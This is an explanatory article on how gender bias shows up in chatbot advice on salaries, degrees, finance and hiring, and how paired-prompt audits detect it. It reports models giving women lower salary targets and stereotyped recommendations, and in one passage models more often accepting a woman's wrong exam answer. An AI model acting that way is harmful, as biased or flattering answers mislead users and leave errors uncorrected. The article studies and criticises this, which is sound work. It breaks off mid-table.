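# Gender bias in chatbot recommendations: how it shows, how it is detected, and what training data can change

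## What counts as gender bias in a chatbot's recommendation

A chatbot's recommendations are gender-biased when they vary systematically with gender though the question gives no reason for it, or when the chatbot assumes a gender nobody mentioned. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People ask them for advice on important decisions, such as what to study, whom to hire and how much money to ask for. In a 2026 survey that HR Dive reported, one in three of 2,131 adults had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate.

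Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My name is Emily. I have eight years of experience and an interview for a marketing manager job in Denver. What starting salary should I ask for?" Another user sends the same message with the name James. If the chatbot suggests $110,000 to Emily, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether her name mattered, even if it is high or low for Denver. If it suggests $118,000 to James, the $8,000 difference still isn't good evidence of bias, because a chatbot can give different figures when the same message is sent twice, and Emily might get the higher figure next time.

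In one example reported in the Women's Agenda article *AI chatbots often give gender biased salary advice*, a chatbot advised a male medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $280,000. The study behind the article, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* by Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), rests on more than one such pair. The researchers asked each model each version of the question 30 times and compared the two sets of answers. In this method, called a paired-prompt audit, the prompts differ in only one attribute, and the tester looks for a difference in the answers that persists when the prompts are repeated.

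Philosophers and lawyers use much the same logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantage because of some trait the person has. It also gives a standard way to check whether the trait is the reason, by asking whether the person would have fared better "but for" the trait, with everything else the same. That comparison is hypothetical for a human employer, but anyone can run it on a chatbot by changing only the trait in the prompt.

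### How a chatbot arrives at a figure

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text, the training corpus, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model learns which words tend to follow which, without anyone teaching it directly what a marketing manager earns. If the corpus often places women's names near lower pay or childcare, the model can learn that pattern in the same way it learns grammar. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, describes how early language models completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "homemaker".

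After pretraining, a model can continue text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it responds helpfully. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate the change with users who typed only "What is 44:4". Before the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model learns from rewards for preferred answers, GPT-4o-mini's answer to a user called Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants. Its answer to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers warn that one or two responses prove nothing. Post-training can also introduce bias, since it depends on people's examples and ratings.

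When somebody uses a chatbot, the model receives more than the question. The company that runs the service usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, quotes the one DeepSeek published, which includes an instruction to give responses that are "socially unbiased and positive in nature". The service may also add stored memory about the user. ChatGPT can keep a name from one conversation to the next, and at the time of OpenAI's study it had access to the user's name in roughly 15% of that user's chats. Another chatbot, Pi, asks for a first name at the start. So Emily's name can be part of the text the model uses to answer her even if she hasn't written it that day.

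The last step is random sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random, with likelier words drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $110,000 and $118,000 are both likely figures, Emily could get either one, partly by chance.

OpenAI's researchers stored the name Ashley or Anthony in ChatGPT's memory and collected many responses to the prompt "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The responses split 5% to 95% between the two readings for one name and 48% to 52% for the other. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the split was 5% to 95% for both names, so a tester who tried only that wording would have found no difference.

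In the same example, a single pair can be badly misleading. If the name has no influence and each reading comes up half the time, Ashley will still get education projects while Anthony gets engineering in one pair out of four (½ × ½), and the reverse will happen in another quarter. There is evidence that the name matters only if one of these outcomes is more common than the other across many pairs.

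An audit of this kind measures the output of the whole system and cannot identify which part of the system produced it. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations to leading models and found consistent differences between men and women. They list pretraining data, post-training, system prompts and sampling as possible sources, which their design cannot tell apart.

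### Whose gender, and who brought it up

Writers on the subject often put three quite different situations under the heading of gender bias.

A gendered default is the gender or gender-typical answer a model produces when the prompt leaves the matter open. For example, a user might ask for a story about a nurse and a surgeon, and the model makes the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he". Defaults can also shape advice. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) studied race rather than gender, and gives the example of a student who asks which universities to consider without hinting at their identity. The chatbot recommended prestigious institutions that historically admitted mostly white students. Leaving race out of the prompt removed the racial stereotypes from the answers, but the answers still fitted white users best.

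Emily and James are in a different situation, because the prompt signals the user's own gender and the advice changes with it. Anything in a prompt that signals the user's gender is a gender cue. "I am a woman" is an explicit cue. Implicit cues include a first name, a pronoun, an adjective ending in a language such as Spanish, and even writing style. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports that models respond to markers of identity in users' choice of words. It also found that models advised higher salaries for women than for men, whereas Born and colleagues found that they advised lower ones, so "bias" cannot be defined as whatever disadvantages women.

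Implicit cues can also be wrong. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which users talked about stereotyped hobbies, foods and drinks. All three small open models they tested made assumptions about the user's gender from these topics, sometimes contradicting what the user had said at the start. If a man discussed clothing design, a model could treat him as a woman. Names pose a different problem because they can also suggest race, age or social class, as Born and colleagues point out. Careful audits therefore use several names for each gender and check that no single name drives the result.

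In the remaining situation, the recommendation affects someone other than the person asking. For example, a manager pastes in two CVs, Emily's and James's, and asks which applicant to interview. The manager's own gender may be unknown and irrelevant. The test for bias is whether the model's assessment of Emily would change if her CV had James's name on it.

Eloundou and colleagues have terms for the last two cases. First-person fairness is fairness toward the user in the chat, such as whether Emily gets advice as good as James's when she asks for help with her own CV. Third-person fairness is fairness toward people whom a model ranks, judges or describes, such as job applicants, borrowers or defendants. Most earlier research on fair algorithms dealt with third-person fairness, because banks, courts and employers were the ones using the software. First-person fairness matters more with chatbots,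 since people may use them more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. The two kinds can overlap. In an example from the same study, Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the answer affects them both. Gendered defaults can also raise either kind of problem, depending on whether the model assumes a gender for the user or for somebody in the text.

### What the user said and what the group suggests

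A chatbot can reasonably take its user's wishes into account. If Emily writes that she has two small children and wants to be home by four, advice to negotiate flexible hours uses what she said. If she gets the same advice only because her name is Emily, the chatbot is guessing from her gender. Born and colleagues observed this pattern in models whose prompts contained nothing about family or preferences. The models ranked flexible hours and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men.

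Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to their group's average, whether or not that average is accurate. Often it is inaccurate. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours* notes that employers' beliefs about groups frequently come from stereotypes rather than sound statistics. Cases where the average is accurate are harder to judge.

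Predicting average differences between women and men is a weak defence of the chatbot's salary advice. Women may care more about flexibility on average, and they may also get lower offers. Harvard Business Review's *Pay Inequality Starts at the Initial Offer* (2026) describes 738,000 initial salary offers in the United States, in which women's averaged 5.5% less than men's after controls for the job and for qualifications. But Emily asked what to request, not what women usually get, and employers' tendency to offer women less is hardly a reason for her to open lower than James.

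The defence is stronger for flexibility, since a good adviser does consider what a client probably wants. Born and colleagues answer that an adviser can't use an average to infer what a person wants when that person has revealed no preferences, and that preferences depend on circumstances. They cite research in which the gap between men's and women's stated preference for family-friendly terms narrowed once people saw how much long-term pay those terms would cost them.

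The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar position on employment in 1978. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had required female employees to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and so draw more pension. Nobody disputed the statistic, but the Court held the practice unlawful because the employment discrimination statute protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. The ruling binds employers, not chatbots, but it shows that an accurate average can still be the wrong basis for deciding how to treat one person.

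It is less clear how much users must say about themselves before a model may tailor its recommendations to their identity. In Kantharuban and colleagues' example, a student who states that she is Black is recommended historically Black colleges, which may be what she wanted. Another student only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves mainly Black communities, and her recommendations shift too, although she didn't ask for that. A salary question that begins "I am a woman" falls between these cases, because the user discloses her gender but not how she wants the model to use it.

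### When the answer should differ

Some questions have different correct answers for men and women. Suppose a user reports a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre and asks whether that is anaemia. Guideline Central's *Haemoglobin Cutoffs to Define Anaemia in Individuals and Populations* lists the World Health Organization's cutoffs as below 130 for men aged 15 to 65 and below 120 for women of that age who are not pregnant. By these cutoffs, the answer is yes for a man and no for a woman, so a chatbot that gave both the same answer would misinform one of them. If the user has not mentioned their sex, the sensible reply is to ask or to give both cutoffs.

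Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected such cases because the word "discriminate" has two senses, to tell apart and to treat unjustly. The United States' compulsory draft applies to men only, and a model that denies this is inaccurate rather than fair. In one of their examples, Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for both sexes. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could do well on those by ignoring gender altogether.

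Storytelling is less clear-cut. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that when users ask for a story, those with female-sounding names get female protagonists more often. Emily may be pleased to get a heroine she didn't request, and it is hard to say what she has lost, but another user might dislike having a character chosen to match her name. OpenAI lists this among the differences that some users might welcome and others might not. An audit can show that such a difference exists, but whether it is a fault depends on the task and on what one thinks "unbiased" should mean, which researchers disagree about.

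### Why recommendations are a revealing test

A chatbot asked for salary advice could reasonably suggest many figures for a marketing manager in Denver. When the prompt includes little about the candidate, the associations the chatbot has learned can influence which figure it chooses. Born and colleagues deliberately gave little information about the candidates in their first study for this reason.

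Sorokovikova and colleagues found that personas affected models' salary advice far more often than their scores on a multiple-choice exam. The exam personas varied by sex, ethnicity and migration status. Of 720 comparisons of exam scores, 5 were statistically significant, and only 2 remained so after a correction for the number of tests. In salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. The two tests were not quite alike, since the exam assigned the persona to the model ("You are a female") and the salary question assigned it to the user. Still, the contrast is roughly what one would expect, because a salary question has a wider range of reasonable answers than an exam question with one right answer. A user who adds her current pay and a rival offer presumably narrows that range.

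## Experiments that change only the user's gender

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, trace the paired-prompt audit back to civil-rights-era investigations of discrimination in hiring and housing. Investigators compared how employers and landlords treated people who differed in little except a trait such as race. Chatbots are much easier to test this way, because researchers can ask one the same question thousands of times at almost no cost. Geiger and colleagues sent 395,200 queries to four versions of ChatGPT in about a day, for $107.60.

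### How a paired-prompt audit works

The tester first chooses a request to keep constant. In Geiger and colleagues' audit, a recent graduate is about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a program manager and asks what salary to open negotiations with. The prompt tells the model to reply with only a dollar figure so that software can read the answers. Few real users would include that instruction, which also suppresses any explanation or caveat the model might have added.

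To vary the gender cue, Geiger and colleagues either included a sentence giving the user's pronouns (she, he or they) or left it out. They also varied the university and the degree subject, and wrote a parallel set of prompts in which the employer asks for advice about the same hire. The combinations came to 7,600 different prompts.

Leaving out the pronoun sentence was a useful control. On the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, women who stated their pronouns got $2,335 more on average than users who stated none, while men who stated theirs got $3,118 more, so women were $783 behind men. Most of the effect came from including a pronoun sentence at all. A tester who compared only the women with the users who stated no pronouns would have wrongly concluded that the model favoured women.

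The more a chatbot's answers vary, the more times a study must repeat each prompt. Suppose the figures it gives Emily and those it gives James each have a standard deviation of $10,000. With one answer each, the difference between them has a standard error of about $14,100 (√2 × $10,000), so chance could easily produce a gap of $8,000. With 100 answers each, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about $1,400, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Geiger and colleagues sent each prompt 13 times to each model, and because every pronoun appeared with every university and degree, they could compare thousands of answers per pronoun.

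The tester then compares the two sets of answers with a significance test, which shows how surprising the difference would be if gender had no effect. With enough queries, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, so the tester also needs the effect size, in dollars or as Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. In Emily's case, d would be 0.8 ($8,000 ÷ $10,000).

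The choice of average also affects the measured gap. ChatGPT tended to suggest salaries in steps of $5,000, so the median (the middle answer) can exaggerate a small difference or hide it. GPT-4o's median suggestion was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, but the means were only $809 apart, about what one would see if one man in six got a figure one step higher. On the three older versions, the medians for men and women were identical even though the means differed.

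Finally, the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons. Geiger and colleagues made 48 comparisons between pronouns. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would look significant even if pronouns had no effect. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) by the number of tests. The researchers applied this correction and also lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. Of the 48 comparisons, 30 still passed.

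If a difference remains after all this, the gender cue caused it, because nothing else differed between the two sets of prompts. Ordinary pay statistics rarely support such a strong conclusion, since the men and women in them differ in many other ways. But the result applies only to the prompt, model version and settings tested. It also doesn't show how many real users encounter the effect, which depends on how many ask such a bare question, what else they mention and whether the model can tell their gender. Measuring that requires real conversations, which OpenAI has but outside researchers mostly lack.

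### Negotiation advice from four models in 2026

Born and colleagues ran two audits of job-negotiation advice, one with open questions and one with a fixed task. They modelled the open questions on what mid-career and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. The user states their gender, is 35 or 45, and works as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Across 6,000 queries, the salary advice for men was $2,408 higher on average (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). Men got the higher figure in all six combinations of age and occupation.

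The researchers also extracted all 139,151 mentions of terms that the answers suggested negotiating and sorted them into categories. Standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally for both sexes, but less standard ones did not. Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, while answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options.

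The 80% is women's share of the answers that mentioned childcare support, so it measures how unevenly the advice was distributed, not how often women received it. If the term came up in only 50 answers, 40 of them to women, the figure would still be 80%, even though barely more than 1% of some 3,000 answers to women would have contained it.

The audit with the fixed task was bigger and stricter. Born and colleagues preregistered it, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't pick the most striking comparison afterwards. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This time only a first name and matching pronouns signalled gender. All the names were stereotypically White, so the results may not carry over to other groups. Each model recommended a target salary and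 a salary range, then ranked 25 negotiable terms by priority.

All four models advised men to ask for more money than women. The average gap was $5,820 (95% confidence interval $5,547 to $6,092), but it ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues emphasize the shared direction more than the average. The average depends on how much each model counts, and a user gets advice from only one model at a time.

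Cohen's d ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the figures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a man would be higher than a randomly chosen answer to a woman about 54% of the time at d = 0.14 and about 65% at d = 0.56, compared with 50% if gender had no effect. So even with the most biased of the four models, many women would get a higher figure than many men, and no user could detect the bias from her own answer alone.

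The models also gave men wider ranges to negotiate within. Claude's ranges spanned an average of $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as the models encouraging men to pursue a broader set of outcomes. Part of the difference may follow from men's higher targets, if a model sets its range as a percentage of the salary.

For the ranked terms, the researchers report odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank a term higher for women, and below 1, higher for men. The ratio was 2.32 for remote or hybrid work, 2.26 for parental leave and 1.61 for flexible hours, but 0.63 for relocation assistance and 0.61 for stock options or equity. If a model put remote work in the top half of the list for 50% of men, a ratio of 2.32 would mean it did so for about 70% of women. If it did the same with equity for 50% of men, a ratio of 0.61 would mean about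 38% of women. The percentages differ by less than the ratios might suggest because the ratios compare odds, not probabilities.

Of the 25 terms, 10 ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Finding so many significant differences isn't too surprising, because a test with 80,000 queries will detect very small effects. Born and colleagues call many of the effects on individual terms modest.

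The individual gaps are small, but together they closely fit an old stereotype. The researchers asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly each term belongs to the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term to the caregiver role, the less the models prioritised it for men relative to women. The correlation was -0.71, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. With only 25 terms, the confidence interval is wide (-0.86 to -0.45), but all of it is well below zero.

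### From a salary target to actual pay

A gap of $5,820 sounds modest for a well-paid manager, but raises are usually percentages, so a gap in starting pay grows. Suppose the full $5,820 carries over into pay, and that both employees then get raises of 3% a year for 30 years. The total difference is

$5,820 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $277,000.

The same calculation gives about $76,000 with Llama's gap and about $757,000 with Claude's. These totals are not discounted, so a dollar in 30 years counts as much as a dollar today. At a discount rate of 3%, the $277,000 falls to about $175,000.

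This is only an illustration, and its first assumption is the weakest, because an opening request may not become the salary. The employer may have a fixed pay band or settle on the same figure with both candidates. The user may also ignore the chatbot, ask a friend or already have a number in mind. Born and colleagues measured only the advice and did not test whether users follow it. They cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation influence how they bargain, so an effect on pay is plausible, but its size is unknown.

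### Earlier salary audits

Geiger and colleagues had found a much smaller gap in the same direction two years earlier. The table shows the average salary that each version of ChatGPT suggested for "he" minus the average for "she".

| ChatGPT version | Employee asks | Employer asks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | +$847 | +$331 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | +$783 | −$339 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | +$1,324 | +$132 |
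| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +$809 | −$551 |

All four gaps in the employee column are significant, at about 1% of the salary. None of the gaps in the employer column passed the researchers' threshold, and two of them favour women. This difference may be due to how the prompts signalled gender, rather than to whether ChatGPT was advising a woman or judging her. The employee stated her pronouns in a separate sentence, which is a more conspicuous cue than the employer's sentence beginning "She has a bachelor's degree".

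Gender was also one of the weaker influences in this audit. GPT-4 Turbo suggested $22,907 more on average to employees than to employers discussing the same job. GPT-4o, released about a month later, suggested over $12,000 more to employees than GPT-4 Turbo did. For a graduate using ChatGPT in mid-2024, the model version could therefore affect the suggested salary more than her pronouns did. The researchers mainly criticize the models' inconsistency, and they decline to call the models either biased or unbiased in general.

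Born and colleagues found a larger gap, but they used different jobs, prompts and cues, so the increase doesn't show that chatbots became more biased between 2024 and 2026.

Sorokovikova and colleagues tested a wider set of models and personas. They found 111 significant differences in 400 salary comparisons. If their threshold was the usual 5%, chance alone would produce only about 20, so it does not explain all of them. For each combination of four models, five professional fields and two levels of seniority, the researchers compared one pair of sexes, six pairs of ethnicities and three pairs of migrant types. So only 40 of the comparisons were between a man and a woman, and the total of 111 does not show how many of those 40 differed significantly.

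The researchers then combined the personas that received the highest average advice into a "male Asian expatriate" and those that received the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The expatriate received significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. This shows how far the effects of several attributes can add up, but it isn't evidence of a typical gap, because the researchers chose the extremes.

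In another experiment, a user answered an exam question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. Wherever the responses differed significantly by gender, the model was more likely to accept the answer from a woman, even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to agree with users from groups that are often stereotyped. This apparent favour does little to help a student whose mistakes go uncorrected.

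The best-known salary figures associated with this study, $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man, are not in its text or tables. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) attributes them to ChatGPT's o3 model and credits the screenshots to Ivan Yamshchikov, a co-author of the study. The paper does not list o3 among its five models. The example is an anecdote reported alongside the study, and its gap is far larger than the typical one. The article also reports that the gaps were widest in law and medicine, and that advice for men and women was nearly identical in the social sciences.

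For Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a blogger asked o3 the same question once for each sex and got a higher salary figure for the woman. A single try proves little, as was true of the original screenshots. When he let the model explain its figure, the answer included the claim that female physicians earn some 15 to 20% less than male ones, and a recommendation to open 5 to 10% above the local 75th percentile to offset this. A model that has learned about the pay gap from its training text can therefore give a woman a lower or a higher figure because of it. This might partly explain why Kearney and colleagues, who signalled gender through users' wording, found higher salary advice for women.

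### Advice on what to study

In English, users can easily ask for advice without revealing their gender. This is harder in Italian, because most nouns and adjectives have a masculine and a feminine form. For example, an undecided male student is *indeciso* and an undecided female student is *indecisa*. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend five university degrees, and changed only these word endings between prompts.

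In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both students. Its other three recommendations were medicine, communication and biotechnology for the man, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology for the woman. The temperature was set to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from sampling.

To measure this across thousands of answers, the researchers scored each list by how much science and engineering (STEM) it contained. A STEM degree in first place gets 5 points, one in second place 4, and so on down to 1, so a list of five STEM degrees scores 15. They then calculated how far the scores for one group would have to move, on average, to match those for another. The distance was 1.20 points between masculine and feminine prompts, but only 0.36 between masculine prompts and prompts with no information about the student. The models therefore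 gave male students much the same advice as students with no description, and the feminine ending changed that advice.

About 7% of the lists for feminine prompts scored 0 or 1, meaning they contained almost no STEM, while the lists for everyone else rarely scored below 4. However, the recommendations to women covered a wider range of subjects, and Benedetto and colleagues also count the narrower range offered to men as a bias.

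Adding a typical Italian first name increased the gap from 1.20 to 1.73 points. Word endings alone accounted for 61 to 76% of the gap seen with names, depending on the measure. Auditors who removed the names from Italian prompts and treated those prompts as neutral would therefore miss most of the gap.

These averages combine three ways of asking. When the prompt told the model "You are a student", the gap between the masculine and feminine versions was 2.62 points. It was 0.57 when a parent asked on behalf of a son or daughter, and 0.50 when students asked for themselves. A half-point gap would result if one STEM degree swapped places with the non-STEM degree just below it in every second list. Students normally ask for themselves, so the effect they encounter is probably closer to 0.50 than to the overall average. Benedetto and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias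 have worked for ordinary questions without removing the underlying association, which reappears when the wording is unusual.

Newer models were not reliably less biased. Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the older GPT-3.5 was among the least biased on one measure. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the differences in STEM scores by about a quarter but had little effect on which subjects the models recommended overall.

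Small open models, which anyone can download and build into a school's chatbot, show the same stereotypes when the prompt states the user's gender. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B with 360 student profiles that combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. The models steered women toward social sciences and development studies and men toward engineering and computer science. They disproportionately recommended gender studies and social work to transgender students. The basic prompt gave no field of study, so the models had little except the student's identity to base a subject on. The models also favored universities in the United States and the United Kingdom, which made up between 52 and 80% of recommendations, whatever the student's nationality.

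### Money, health and everyday advice

Financial advice is harder to audit than salary advice because there is no single number to compare. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) therefore asked GPT-4o both to advise an invented Indian user and to estimate the user's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. The dataset contains 31,734 answers for personas that differ in gender, age, education, employment, district and caste.

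When the prompts contained no district or caste, GPT-4o estimated a starting amount 60.1% higher for men than for otherwise identical women (Rs 264,700 against Rs 165,400). After the advice, the men were 46.8% ahead, so the gap shrank in relative terms. Most of it was already present in the model's initial guess about the user, before any advice.

The difference in means comes from a minority of very large guesses, mostly for older personas. The median starting figure was Rs 27,000 for men and Rs 25,000 for women, a gap of 8% instead of 60%, and the median starting wealth was the same for both. The gap between medians is not always smaller, though. The median monthly income after the advice was Rs 18,000 for men and Rs 10,000 for women.

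When the prompt named the user's district, the starting gap almost disappeared, falling to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies on gender when it has no geographic information. That may well be right, but some of the drop could come from leaving out 70-year-olds, who had the largest gap. The paper's overview of the dataset lists a single age for the district personas, while the others range from 18 to 70.

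The district personas are the best test of the advice itself, because GPT-4o's estimates of starting wealth are nearly the same for men and women. The model projected that men would gain about Rs 52,000 and women about Rs 47,000, a difference of roughly 10%. This is much smaller than 60%, but differences in estimated starting wealth can't explain it.

Caste had a separate effect, and naming it did not remove the gender gap. Compared with personas from the General category, which covers people outside India's officially disadvantaged groups, projected resources after advice were Rs 72,600 lower for Other Backward Classes, about Rs 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and about Rs 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes.

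The evidence on the wording of the advice is mixed. Mahajan used another language model to judge the answers. By its assessment, GPT-4o steered women toward saving, self-help groups and home-based work, and men toward investing and entrepreneurship. A human review of 200 cases agreed with 97% of the judge's assessments. But counts of keywords for topics such as investment, insurance and debt differed little between the sexes, and the answers were equally long. If the judge is right, the bias lies in how the advice presents these topics, and a keyword filter would not catch it.

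Omitting health advice can be as harmful as giving bad advice. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news story, describes an investigation of ChatGPT by the children's rights organisation Plan International. The chatbot sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys. The investigators worry that this reinforces the false idea that eating disorders mainly affect girls, and boys who have one would miss the warning. ChatGPT also suggested careers in nursing or childcare to girls and in medicine or firefighting to boys, and it encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. The strength of this evidence depends on how many times the investigators asked each question.

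In *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026), the communications consultancy LLYC analyzed nearly 10,000 recommendations to young people on more everyday matters. According to its press release, carried by Taiwan News (2026), models gave fashion advice to women 48% more often than to men and recommended the gym to men twice as often as to women. These relative figures are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since "twice as often" could mean 2% against 1% or 60% against 30%. The direction of the differences agrees with the academic audits, but a consultancy's press release for International Women's Day is weak evidence of their size.

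### The objection that models only predict real preferences

Born and colleagues raise the objection that the models in their study may simply be predicting average preferences. A chatbot has to put the 25 terms in some order, and no order suits everybody. If the objection is right, an adviser who knows only a client's gender would do slightly better by using it.

They reply with the case against statistical discrimination, and add that women's average preferences formed in a world where women expected to do most of the caring and employers penalised part-time work. A model that learns these preferences and bases its advice on them helps to preserve the conditions that produced them. Benedetto and colleagues describe a more literal feedback loop, in which biased recommendations influence what users do and records of that behaviour become training data for later models.

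Born and colleagues' data cannot settle whether the models' advice matches people's real preferences. The 500 raters judged which traditional role each term belongs to, but were not asked what they would want for themselves. The correlation of -0.71 therefore shows that the advice follows the stereotype. Testing whether it also follows real preferences would require surveying people in the same occupations about the same 25 terms and comparing the size of the differences.

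The size of a difference matters because advice can exaggerate the average difference between women and men even when it gets the direction right. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would put remote work among their top priorities. A model that always followed the majority of each gender would recommend it to every woman and no man, turning a 10-point difference in preferences into a 100-point difference in recommendations. It would be wrong about 45% of the women and 45% of the men. The models in the audit were not this extreme.

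Men can lose out too. A father who would have liked parental leave gets a list with equity and relocation nearer the top, and may never think to ask for leave. Born and colleagues argue that such advice has its effect by influencing which terms people choose to negotiate, since people seldom win terms they did not ask for. The bias is also unusually hard to notice, because a user sees only her own list and every item on it looks sensible. An employer, by contrast, can compare its offers to men and women.

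The objection would matter much less in practice if chatbots asked users what they wanted before ranking anything, or if a stated preference reliably overrode the gender cue. Whether a stated preference does so is an open question. Benedetto and colleagues left students' interests out of their prompts to isolate the effect of gender, and they propose as a next step testing whether a student's stated preference outweighs the model's bias.

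## Experiments in which the model assesses other people

The salary audits mostly found that models advised women to ask for less. When models assess job applicants, they more often prefer women, but there are exceptions. Some models also change their choice when the same two candidates appear in a different order.

### Choosing between two CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. He asked which candidate was more qualified, then swapped the names and asked again, so that a better CV would help both sexes equally. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin.

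The effect was small to medium, with a Cohen's h of 0.28 (h is the counterpart of Cohen's d for percentages). If 100 employers each chose between a man and a woman with equivalent CVs, and all followed the model, about 57 would pick the woman. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised women's share of the picks to 58.9% (h = 0.36).

Women had the advantage in every profession, although it was not statistically significant for carpenters. The advantage tended to be larger in professions that employ more women in the United States (a correlation of 0.48). The models therefore seem to combine a general preference for women with occupational stereotypes.

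*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, extended the test to 24 kinds of decision and 20 models. In 12 of the decisions, such as promotions, mortgages and university places, being chosen benefits the person. The models chose women in 56.4% of these cases (h = 0.26), or 54.1% when only the names signalled gender (h = 0.16). The two medical decisions, on triage and an organ transplant, showed no significant difference.

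In the other 12 scenarios, being chosen is bad for the person. The models picked men 51.3% of the time in these, which is close to parity (h = -0.05). If they favoured women across the board, they should have picked men for layoffs and evictions about as often as they picked women for promotions. The only scenario that showed a significant difference by itself was a relationship dispute, in which the models more often held the man at fault.

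### How the order of the candidates distorts the result

In Rozado's CV test, models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time (h = 0.55), so position had about twice as much effect as gender. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly preferred the first candidate, and one preferred the second. In his later report, models chose the first candidate in 57.2% of favourable decisions, while order had little or no effect on unfavourable ones.

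The order in which candidates are listed can create an apparent gender gap or hide a real one. Suppose a model compares two equally good candidates, Emily and James, and picks whoever is listed first 57% of the time, regardless of gender. If the tester always lists Emily first, she wins 57% of the comparisons, and the model appears to favour women. Now suppose another model has the same order effect but also adds 7 percentage points to a woman's chances. Emily wins 64% of the time when listed first and 50% when listed second. A tester who always lists James first will see a tie and conclude that this model is fair.

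| Emily's share of wins | No gender preference | Favours women by 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Emily always first | 57% | 64% |
| James always first | 43% | 50% |
| Each pair shown both ways | 50% | 57% |

Only the last row gives the right answer for both models. Randomising the order also works if there are enough pairs for the effect of order to average out. An employer who runs each comparison only once doesn't get this averaging, so James may miss an interview because his file came second.

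Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found a far more extreme case. Using 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal, they asked six open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" for an interview. The prompt described the two as equally qualified and included no CVs. The table shows how often each model chose the woman, first in the original order, then with the titles reversed.

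| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
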